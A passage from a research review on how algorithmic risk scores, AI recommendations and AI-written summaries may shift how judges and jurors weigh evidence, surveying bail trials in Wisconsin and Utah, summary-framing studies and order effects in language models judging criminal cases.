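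The argument that jurors are reasonably relying on the assistant is much weaker for their evidence ratings. Even if an assistant were right 99% of the time, a juror who treated the customer's identification as stronger evidence because of a recommendation given without reasons would be counting the advice twice.

### The closest studies to a direct test

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a machine's output changes how people see evidence in a criminal case. In the study, 149 American adults acted as forensic examiners and compared a surveillance image of an armed robber with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. Each face came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated how similar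 each face was to the robber's, from 1 to 7, then said which of the three men, if any, was the robber.

Participants gave the face with a score of 98 an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for a score of 90 and 3.20 for a score of 84. They therefore rated the same faces higher by about 17% of the scale when the faces had the top score rather than the bottom one. The scores had no effect on whom participants identified, so recording only identifications would have missed the effect on similarity ratings. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose the face with each score.

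Participants did not rate the faces before seeing the scores. Average ratings can still be compared because the scores were randomly assigned, with every face equally likely to receive each score, but the design can't show how far any one person's rating moved. The effect may not be a coherence shift, since the score was itself an estimate of how similar the faces were. Participants may have anchored on the score or sensibly given it some weight, and either would produce the same pattern.

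Another task in the same study separates these explanations better, though it didn't involve AI advice. The researchers removed the scores and attached a random biographical detail to each of three new faces. Participants rated a man's face 3.53 for similarity to the robber's when told he had committed similar crimes before, compared with 3.14 when told he had served in the Coast Guard. A criminal record has no bearing on what someone's face looks like, so this resembles a coherence shift more closely. The effect on similarity was weak, and the overall test fell just short of significance. The effect on identifications was much larger, with 51% of the people who picked someone choosing the man with the record.

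Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number does, but the two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which were all white in the first and all Black in the second. Most participants were white. Participants may also have been inattentive, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check at the end. Inattention would tend to hide effects rather than create them.

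A study of doctors provides some evidence about how a computer's suggestions affect the reading of ambiguous information. In the first experiment of *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 194 British family doctors read short descriptions of two invented patients, one with chest pain and one who was short of breath, and made an initial diagnosis for each. For one patient, they then saw a long alphabetical list of possible diagnoses from a decision aid. Finally, they all read further details that partly fitted the initial diagnosis.

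The doctors' certainty about their initial diagnosis fell on average by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with the list and by 0.72 points without it. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. In two further experiments, the researchers measured how doctors evaluated the clinical information, which is the medical counterpart of an evidence rating. Across the experiments, the list had no clear and consistent effect, but doctors who felt sure of their first diagnosis searched for less information and evaluated it with more bias.

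Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that a doctor who finds her own diagnosis on the list may become more confident and therefore more biased. They had designed the list to reduce bias by reminding doctors of alternatives. Their results don't establish this, but it fits the legal experiments without AI, in which distortion grew with confidence in the leading verdict. If they are right, the same list might affect users differently, depending on what they already think. The doctors' results are weak evidence about assistants that give a single recommendation, which is a different kind of help.

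*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured how strongly people held a view before and after they read an AI's answer, but not how they judged evidence. In a fact-checking task, people who started with weak views changed them substantially more than those who started with strong ones. Answers that expressed medium confidence changed weak views the most. If the same is true of jurors, advice at the start of a trial should matter more than advice at the end, and an assistant that admits some doubt could be more persuasive than one that sounds certain.

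### What a direct test would need

Carbone's murder case, with its randomized evidence and repeated ratings, is a good starting point. Researchers could show one group an AI recommendation to convict, another a recommendation to acquit, and a third no recommendation. They would have to choose the recommendation at random so that it didn't depend on the strength of the evidence.

Researchers should then compare everyone in each group, not just the people who convicted, because the recommendation may change who convicts. If it persuades some doubtful participants to convict, the average shift among those who convict could fall even though every participant shifted further toward guilt than they would have alone.

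To judge whether participants rely on the AI sensibly, the researchers would have to tell them truthfully how often it is right and what it has read, and vary its accuracy between groups. Sensible participants should shift their views further toward the AI's recommendation when it is right 90% of the time than when it is right 60% of the time.

Stating the AI's accuracy may not be enough, however. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared people's responses to AI recommendations with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The AI recommended either "Over 21" or "Under 21". People's beliefs nearly always moved toward the recommendation or stayed the same, but people differed in how they updated, and many seemed to use simpler rules than Bayesian updating. The results suggest that telling people the AI's overall accuracy may do little to change those rules when they already have a roughly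 correct idea of it. The paper proposes that people may also need to know how much the AI's prediction overlaps with their own information. The study measured people's beliefs about the answer but did not ask them to rate the evidence separately.

The evidence ratings would also need to be worded so that they measure how strong the customer's identification is as evidence, not how likely it is to be right. Researchers could ask how likely the customer was to pick out Parry's photograph if the man at the gate was Parry, and how likely if he was someone else. A bare recommendation gives the juror no reason to change either answer, so a change would be much better evidence of bias. Untrained people may find these questions hard, so the researchers would need to check that participants understood them.

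Researchers could also tell participants, after they have read the evidence, that the recommendation was chosen at random, and then ask for the ratings again. Someone who had only taken the AI's opinion into account should return to roughly the ratings she would have given without it. If she still finds the customer more convincing than people who never saw a recommendation do, the advice has changed how she reads the evidence, and learning that it was random has not reversed the change.

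Such an experiment would need a large sample to detect a modest effect. If participants varied as much as the students who convicted in Carbone's study, researchers would need about 50 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point increase in the shift from an AI recommendation, which would roughly double it. For the same chance of detecting a quarter-point increase, they would need about 800 people in each group.

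## Do working judges follow algorithmic risk scores?

Risk scores change judges' decisions in a small share of cases. In randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah, judges who saw a score made the decision it recommended about 6 percentage points more often than judges who did not. These trials, and the observational studies alongside them, measured bail and sentencing decisions. None had judges rate evidence, so they cannot show whether machine advice produces a coherence shift. They also studied simple scoring formulas rather than the language models that courts are now starting to use.

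### What a score tells the judge

Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with money from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. The judge receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag if the risk of a violent crime is high. Local rules then turn these into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment, which the judge is free to ignore.

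The formula is crude by current standards. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers. They cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, between 0.64 and 0.73. A value of 0.7 means that if one defendant went on to offend or miss court and another didn't, the tool gives the first a higher score 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

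All of this concerns what the defendant may do next. If Parry had no record and came before a court that used the PSA, his scores would be low whether or not he had taken the cash box. The formula doesn't use evidence from the customer, the gate log or the neighbour, so a judge who follows a score has no reason to re-rate the evidence of guilt. She isn't acting as a fact-finder at a bail hearing anyway, since she is deciding what to do with someone whose guilt hasn't been decided.

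### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people under arrest soon appear before a commissioner, a judicial officer who either releases them on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or requires them to deposit cash bail first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab put the PSA printout in the file for a random half of these hearings and withheld it from the rest. The prosecutor and defence lawyer also saw the printout, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments.

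Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the hearings, treating the decisions as those of a single judge. The researchers knew what the PSA recommended even when the judge did not. Without a printout, the judge went against the recommendation in 30% of hearings, usually by choosing a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail. With a printout, this fell to about 24%, an increase in agreement of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

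In the trial's own counts, judges who had not seen the recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that figure as the rate at which judges who saw the recommendations followed them. Most of what looks like following was therefore agreement that would have occurred without the recommendation. This problem would be worse in New York City, where the release assessment recommended release without bail in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. A judge who released everyone without bail and never read the assessment would appear to follow it 88% of the time.

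A score can also influence a judge's decisions without changing the overall rate much. In Dane County, the printout made the judge more likely to impose cash bail on defendants for whom the PSA recommended it, and apparently a little less likely to impose it on the others. Overall, the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of hearings without the printout and 26% with it.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found the same modest effect. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45% on signature bonds when they had the printout and 58% when they didn't. Nearly all of the difference was due to commissioners setting bail of $500 or less, the mildest form of cash bail, more often when they had the printout.

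To test whether the scores made decisions more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then offends or misses court. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. But because of random assignment, the groups with and without printouts contain, on average, the same proportion of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If ten fewer of these people per thousand cases receive signature bonds in the group with printouts, then ten more per thousand must face unnecessary cash bail. The researchers can therefore use the outcomes of people given signature bonds to estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups, even though the total number of errors in each stays unknown.

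Showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout made no significant difference to the error rate. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made on missed court dates and on violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Replacing the judge with a large language model available in 2024 also gave worse results.

Defendants did not behave differently either. In the final report, 28% of those in the printout group were arrested or charged for a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the PSA sorted defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred very few people, perhaps 5%. If they are right, giving the score more weight would have helped judges little.

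### Iowa, Utah, Virginia and Texas

*A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that the same lab began in Polk County, Iowa, in January 2018. Judges received the PSA report only when the defendant's booking number was even. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 58% of cases, compared with 83% in a similar trial in Linn County, also in Iowa. The Polk County disagreements were mostly about how closely to supervise people on release. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues also give early figures for new offences and days in jail, but they refused to endorse them because only the quickest cases had finished.

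*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later draft on Polk County, which found that the PSA led judges to make more lenient decisions and more harsh ones, with fewer in between. Reoffending did not change. There were signs that more people missed court, though the researchers had several competing explanations.

The Utah trial is the largest, with 9,855 cases in four counties. It also isolates the judge's decision better than the Dane County trial, because Utah judges made the first bail decision alone, from a paper file, without hearing from any lawyer. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that these judges' decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, matching them in 42% of cases without the score and 48% with it.

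The table, calculated from the counts and percentages in the two trials, separates the cases by what the PSA recommended.

| Trial and recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, release without bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, stricter than release | 85% | 84% |

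The Dane County judge, who was more lenient than the PSA, moved more toward cash bail than toward release, while the Utah judges, who were harsher than the PSA, moved more toward release. The score removed about a fifth of the disagreements between judge and PSA in Dane County and a tenth in Utah. This is roughly in line with the mock-verdict experiments, in which people moved 11% to 16% of the way toward an AI's assessment, though the measures aren't strictly comparable.

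Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, aiming to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. These changes offset each other, so neither the incarceration rate nor reoffending detectably fell. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so it is weaker evidence of the score's effects than the trials are.

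A score's influence can also wear off. An earlier version of the Virginia paper reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

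This evidence is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that the effects have been modest at most. They also draw on a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools. Nielsen and colleagues note that this effect was no longer significant when the reviewers excluded the 11 studies with a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias. It does show that judges don't defer to scores wholesale. But it is less informative about automation bias in the strict sense, because none of these studies looked separately at what judges did when the case file showed that the score was wrong.

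### Resistance, or selective use?

Judges may resist machine advice. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), one judge who had used the PSA said, "I kind of pretty much disregarded the risk scores." A 2013 study cited by Nielsen and colleagues estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use risk tools complied only formally. The fading effects in Virginia and Texas are also consistent with resistance.

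A judge might instead accept a score only when it fits a view she has already formed. This would be closer to a coherence shift, since her leaning would determine how reliable the score seemed. The interviews also give some support for this. Judges looked first at the violence flag and at whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They followed the recommendation only in some cases, depending partly on their own assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A judge who starts from the charge probably has a leaning before she looks at the score.

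It is hard to tell these two explanations apart from decisions alone. Suppose a judge reads a file, estimates a 30% chance that the defendant will miss court, and leans toward release. She then sees a risk score that implies either a 10% or a 50% chance. If she resists scores, her estimate might move to 28% or 32%, respectively. If she absorbs only what suits her, it might move to 18% or 31%. If she gives the score steady weight, it might move to 25% or 35%. She might well release the defendant in all six cases, so the court record would look the same.

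Researchers need a judge's own estimate before and after she sees a score, in some cases where the score matches her first estimate and some where it differs. The scores would have to be genuine in a real court, but researchers could still choose at random when to show them. Existing records offer a rougher substitute. Researchers could train a statistical model on the cases without scores to predict how judges usually treat a given kind of file, then use it to estimate which way judges were leaning before they saw a score in the other cases. The Utah data suit this well because Imai and colleagues have everything the judges saw, including the arresting officers' sworn statements.

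In the table, the Utah judges released more people when the PSA advised release but didn't become stricter when it advised strictness, although they had less room to move in that direction. This is evidence against a simple version of selective use, in which harsh judges take from the score only what supports harshness. It doesn't fit complete resistance either, because their decisions did shift. But these are averages, and a judge who is harsh in general can still lean toward release in a particular case. Madison365 quotes a Dane County commissioner who called a decision about a man with several misdemeanour charges and one missed court date a "close call" and followed the recommendation to release him. Scores might influence judges most in cases like that, where the judge has only a weak leaning.

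### Different use for different defendants

The most suggestive evidence that judges use risk scores selectively comes from comparing groups of defendants. Nielsen and colleagues report that judges in Virginia departed from the score toward leniency for young defendants and toward severity for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that being married or employed also predicted more lenient departures. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often, which suggests that some of the disparity arises when judges depart from them.

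This resembles the experiment on Dutch schoolteachers, who were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped minority. However, the final Dane County report found no change in its measures of racial fairness. According to Nielsen and colleagues, a preliminary analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the PSA tended to widen the existing gap between male and female defendants but did not alter the influence of race. They also report that the Texas study found no increase in racial disparities.

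Judges who follow risk scores more closely for some groups than for others don't give every score the same weight, but this doesn't show that they had already made up their minds about the individual defendant. A Virginia judge may agree with the score that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think him less blameworthy because of his age. She would then depart from the score because sentencing has aims other than managing risk. Stevenson and Doleac interpret the departures as a sign of such aims.

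That explanation works poorly for race, which is not a legitimate reason for a longer sentence. Bias is a more natural explanation, although the judges may also have known things about the cases that the researchers didn't. Such knowledge sometimes helps. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are a weak predictor of misconduct. On balance, the group differences make it more plausible that judges use the scores selectively, but they are no better evidence of a leaning about the case than of a general attitude to a group.

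### From bail to verdicts and conversation

The most transferable lessons are about method, and they apply equally to verdicts. Testing whether judges follow an assistant requires knowing how often they would have agreed with it anyway, and examining cases where its advice favored leniency separately from those where it favored severity.

The size of the effect generalizes less well to jurors using AI assistants. Bail judges see the same kind of score repeatedly and can learn to discount it. A juror may use an AI assistant in only one trial, with no chance to learn how far to trust it. An assistant that recommends a verdict has also processed the evidence, whereas the PSA is based only on the defendant's history. The juror therefore has more reason to give weight to the assistant's recommendation, but is also more likely to count the same evidence twice.

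Utah may offer a partial test of whether a risk score can affect how judges interpret past facts. Judges there set bail while also deciding whether the officer's statement about what had happened gave probable cause for the arrest. Because chance determined who saw the score, researchers could check whether judges found probable cause more often when they saw a high score. The score shouldn't matter to that decision, except through any criminal history that the judge could already see. But if judges nearly always find probable cause, an effect would be hard to detect, and ratings of the officer's statement would be more informative.

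Several of the judges interviewed paid little attention to PSA scores but wanted to see the details behind them, and one called the box listing the risk factors the most important part. A score offers few details, but a conversational assistant can supply as many as the judge asks for. Judges' disregard for scores is therefore weak evidence that they would disregard an assistant's detailed reasons.

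## Do AI summaries tilt the evidence before anyone weighs it?

Unlike a risk score, which leaves the case file unchanged, an AI summary can replace the file. A judge or juror who starts with the summary may therefore see evidence that already favors one side, even if every sentence is true and none recommends a verdict. In one experiment, shoppers chose quite differently after reading AI summaries of product reviews than after reading the reviews themselves. In another, law students judged legal claims much the same with or without AI summaries, though the summaries were too short to tilt the evidence much. Both experiments measured people's conclusions, not their ratings of individual items of evidence.

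### How an accurate summary can tilt a case

An assistant could summarise the case against Parry, the garden centre employee, like this:

> Parry's code opened the gate at 6.40. A customer saw a man leave by the side gate and later picked out Parry's photograph. Parry's neighbour remembers him being home by half past six.

Or it could produce this:

> A customer at the far end of the car park saw a man leave at dusk and later picked out Parry's photograph. Parry's code opened the gate at 6.40, but other staff knew the code. A neighbour remembers Parry being home by 6.30. If the neighbour is right, someone else used his code.

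Both summaries are accurate, but the shorter one omits the distance, the poor light and the fact that other staff knew the code, so a juror who relies on it will probably start by rating the identification higher. That higher rating helps give her a leaning, but it isn't a coherence shift yet, because she is judging sensibly from what she has read.

The linear example of a coherence shift shows how this could grow. Without an assistant, the juror's leaning settled at 0.1, twice the average of her four initial ratings. If a summary drops the caveats from the weaker prosecution item, so that her initial rating of it is 0.4 instead of 0.2, both the average and the leaning double.

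Suppose the summary instead leaves out one of the two defence items, which each started at −0.2. The other three items average 0.13, so her leaning is 0.27. When she later finds the missing item in the file, she at first rates it at −0.07 instead of −0.2. In this model she would eventually recover, because the final ratings depend only on what she has read, not when. Real jurors may recover less fully if beliefs become harder to change once settled, as Simon and Read expect.

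Even a summary that omits nothing important must put the evidence in some order. Later evidence had more influence on the Polish judges and on the people who decided Hans's case, so a summary that ended with the neighbour might help Parry. If the same holds for a judge who reads the summary first and the file afterwards, the file should influence her more than the summary. She loses that protection if she reads only the summary or rereads it just before deciding.

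A summary can also turn separate items into a single story, such as that Parry let himself in with his code, took the cash box and left by the side gate, where a customer saw him. This assumes that Parry used the code and that he was the person the customer saw, though both points are disputed. The story leaves out the neighbour, so the alibi can only come up afterwards, as something that doesn't fit. A story may also increase the feedback strength, so that the ratings move further even if each one was right at the start.

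A summary would keep conflicts visible by stating each weakness alongside the item of evidence it affects and pointing out which items can't both be true. It needn't make the two sides look equally strong, since often they aren't. A fair test is whether people who read only the summary initially rate each item about the same as people who read the full record. A literature search found no study that had applied this test to a legal summary.

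### Law students with one-sentence summaries

Nielsen and colleagues tested AI summaries on 206 students from nine American law schools in early 2022. Each student read three complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their claims. The complaints concerned racial discrimination at work, a breach of a company's operating agreement, and debt collection. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of its text, both, or neither. The same model produced the summaries and the highlighting, which was darker on words that had influenced the summary more.

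Students with only highlighting took just under 16 minutes on average, 30% less than students with no AI help, who took just over 22 minutes. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both summaries and highlighting took longer than those with only highlighting. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

The students also rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win, which is closer to a leaning than to an evidence rating. Neither the summaries nor the highlighting had a detectable effect on it. This is mildly reassuring, because the summaries presented the plaintiffs' allegations as facts. In one, the defendant "wrongfully attempted to collect a debt allegedly owed by plaintiff", which treats the wrongdoing as established and only the debt as alleged. If such wording easily swayed readers, students who saw it should have favoured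 the plaintiffs more.

The study is a weak test of whether summaries tilt evidence. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, so the summaries had no conflicting evidence to leave out, and a one-sentence summary has little room to arrange events into a story. Students could also see the full complaint beside the questions, many of which directed them back to the text. A judge with one afternoon for several thousand pages has less chance to check a summary against the original.

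The researchers also used only summaries that two lawyers had both rated as ready to publish, and 58 of the 100 they considered met that standard. With about 50 students in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect, because their tests of whether groups had performed equally well could rule out only differences of at least half a standard deviation. The experiment therefore suggests only that a good one-sentence summary does little harm to someone who also reads the document.

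The highlighting is arguably a better test of emphasis because it covered the whole text and made some passages stand out. In a parallel paper, the researchers found that it did not change how students divided their time among sections. Students with highlighting also did no better than others on questions whose answers it had marked. They seem to have read faster but not more selectively.

### How often language models change the framing

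In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how far summaries depart from their sources. They had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model then labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted how often a summary's label differed from its source's.

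They also tested whether the summaries gave too much weight to how a text began. They divided each source into thirds and scored how close in meaning the summary was to each third, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third.

On average, the label changed in 22% of cases, and 6% of the summaries favoured the beginning. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025), covers two more models and gives figures of 26% and 10%.

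A summary can tilt the evidence without stating anything false. In one of the reviews, the owner of a tablet praises its apps, speed and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The summary kept the praise for the apps and most of the complaints, but left out the speed, the appearance and the remark that the owner still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. The label changed from neutral to negative.

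Most of the changes were no more dramatic than this. In the earlier version of the study, the framing switched completely between positive and negative in less than 1% of the news summaries and 2% to 4% of the review summaries. The researchers' method would also count the labelling model's mistakes as changes in framing, so some of the milder changes may not be real.

Any short summary loses something, even when a person writes it. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones, looking for framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission that shape how readers interpret an event. The models' summaries often had higher rates of framing than the human ones, particularly on science and public health, though the rates varied considerably with how the models had been trained.

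Neither study used legal documents. Trial records could be harder to summarise fairly than news or reviews, because so much of them is people contradicting each other. But a court could tell an assistant to preserve the contradictions, which people don't usually do when they ask for news summaries.

Summaries can become more similar to their source overall and still favour the beginning more often. Alessa and colleagues had one model summarise each third of a review separately and then join the parts. Average similarity to the source rose from 0.84 to 0.91, but the share of summaries that favoured the beginning over the middle also rose, from 7% to 15%.

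### How tilted summaries affect readers

Alessa and colleagues also ran the clearest experiment on whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they picked reviews whose framing a summary had changed drastically, then had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

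The effect is so large partly because the researchers chose extreme examples. If only a few summaries in a hundred reverse a review's message, a typical summary must change far fewer decisions. For a court, though, the rare reversals may matter more than the average effect, because a judge who hasn't read the file can't tell when a summary has reversed its meaning.

The experiment measured what people said they would buy, not how they rated a product's battery or sound. Its lesson for courts is that a summary can change the information people start with enough to change what they decide. It doesn't show that the summaries made anyone reason badly, since people who read different things have good reason to reach different conclusions.

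*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) points the same way. It tests whether a summary at the top of search results moves people's attitudes, intentions and policy views toward the summary's position, and it suggests that people use the summary as a shortcut. Summaries would then be most influential when readers have little time or little interest in checking, which could easily be true of a judge with a long list of routine hearings.

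The shoppers read either a review or its summary, but a judge can read both. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants see both an AI summary and a user's review of the same product. The researchers vary which comes first and whether each is positive or negative, and participants give their impressions of the product at three stages.

A legal version could vary whether the summary favours the prosecution or the defence while keeping the full record the same. Half of the mock jurors would read the summary first and half would read it last. If they rated each item of evidence after each document, researchers could distinguish a coherence shift, in which jurors read the record in light of the summary, from a case in which reading the full record corrects the summary's tilt.

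### Order effects in the models' own judgments

A tilt in a summary could come from how the model weighs evidence. Bessis and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on six Polish criminal cases that judges, lawyers and lay people had also decided. As in the original study, they reversed the order of the incriminating and exonerating halves and asked for an intermediate judgment in about half of the trials. Under the basic instructions, each model made 720 final judgments of guilt on the same ten-point scale, each in a fresh session.

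The table gives the average final ratings, with the people's results for comparison. A positive difference means that the later half had more influence.

| Who judged | Intermediate judgment? | Incriminating half first | Exonerating half first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | no | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | no | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
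| GPT-5.2 | no | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both models showed a recency effect, as people did. GPT-4o's was at least as large as the human effect, while GPT-5.2's was about a third as large. Each trial used a randomly chosen case, so small differences in the averages may partly reflect which cases came up. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2.

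The intermediate judgment made GPT-4o rate defendants as more guilty in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating half came first and 1.27 when it came last, whereas in people it had simply strengthened the influence of the later half. GPT-5.2's ratings rose noticeably only when the incriminating half came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may be anchoring on its own earlier answer, but they would need further experiments to tell. For instance, asking the model an unrelated question at the halfway point would show whether answering twice makes a difference by itself.

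The researchers then tried three other sets of instructions, telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not measurably change GPT-5.2's. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating nearly doubled GPT-5.2's order effect, adding 0.39 points. None of the instructions removed the order effect from either model.

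These results may understate what careful prompting can do. The models had to reply with only a number, and the researchers didn't ask for written reasoning because it would have interfered with the test of intermediate judgments. An assistant that first lists the evidence on both sides might be less sensitive to order. The study also measured ratings of guilt, not of the evidence, so it can't show whether the models have coherence shifts of their own.

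It is also unclear how an order effect in judging would carry over to summarising. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to late evidence when judging guilt, but the models that Alessa and colleagues tested gave more space to the beginning of a text when summarising. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the models and texts were different. But a court can't predict from a model's verdicts which part of a file will get too little space in its summary. Researchers could test this by having a model summarise the Polish cases in both orders, then asking people who had seen only the summaries to rate each item of evidence.

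### Do models stick to a first impression?

A model that settles on a view early might write the rest of its summary to fit. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested something close to this with JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. Wu had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and they made about 432,000 decisions in all. The simulated jurors decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant pleaded for sympathy, expressed remorse or offered a justification.

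The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Among the newest models in the study, the figure was 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for GPT-5.5 and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wu compares this with research in which most human jurors kept their first opinion, and concludes that the models' early impressions are "sticky".

The design doesn't support that conclusion well. The simulated jurors decided the case separately with and without the statement, so they had no earlier verdict to stick to. An unchanged verdict may just mean that a plea for sympathy added little to the evidence, in which case ignoring it was reasonable. A better test would be to ask the model for a verdict, show it the statement in the same conversation, ask again, and compare the second verdict with one from a model that saw everything at once.

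When the statements did change verdicts, they often made them harsher. Average severity rose for 15 of the 20 models and fell for five, though never by more than 0.6 points on a 15-point scale. Some of the written reasons suggest that the statements changed how the models interpreted the rest of the case. One simulated juror acquitted without the statement but convicted with it, reasoning that the defendant's inconsistent statements weakened her credibility. This resembles a coherence shift, but it could also be a fair response to what she said, and Wu did not collect the evidence ratings that could settle the question.

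The simulated jurors' backgrounds mattered more consistently than remorse or emotional appeal. For most models, a statement helped a defendant more when the juror's politics matched the defendant's background. This suggests that a model's interpretation of a case can depend heavily on the information it is given about the reader, which could matter if an assistant keeps a profile of the judge who uses it. It is not evidence that an assistant without a role favors one side, because Wu instructed the models to play these roles.

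### Which side argues better

In most trials, an assistant would summarise both the evidence and each side's arguments about it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of the lawyers' arguments affects a model's decision. They took 15 real appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four language models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models then acted as judges in 24,000 trials.

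The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won half the time if skill made no difference.

Some of this is appropriate, because a judge should respond to a good argument. Advocates did slightly better when the researchers gave them the arguments the real lawyers used, so legal substance seems to influence the models. But the models also responded to something that human readers didn't value. GPT-4o consistently persuaded the models least, whereas neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

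The order of the arguments mattered too. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% with the weakest set-up, a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Three of the 20 judges consistently favoured the first position and five the second. With the other 12, reversing the order could help either side.

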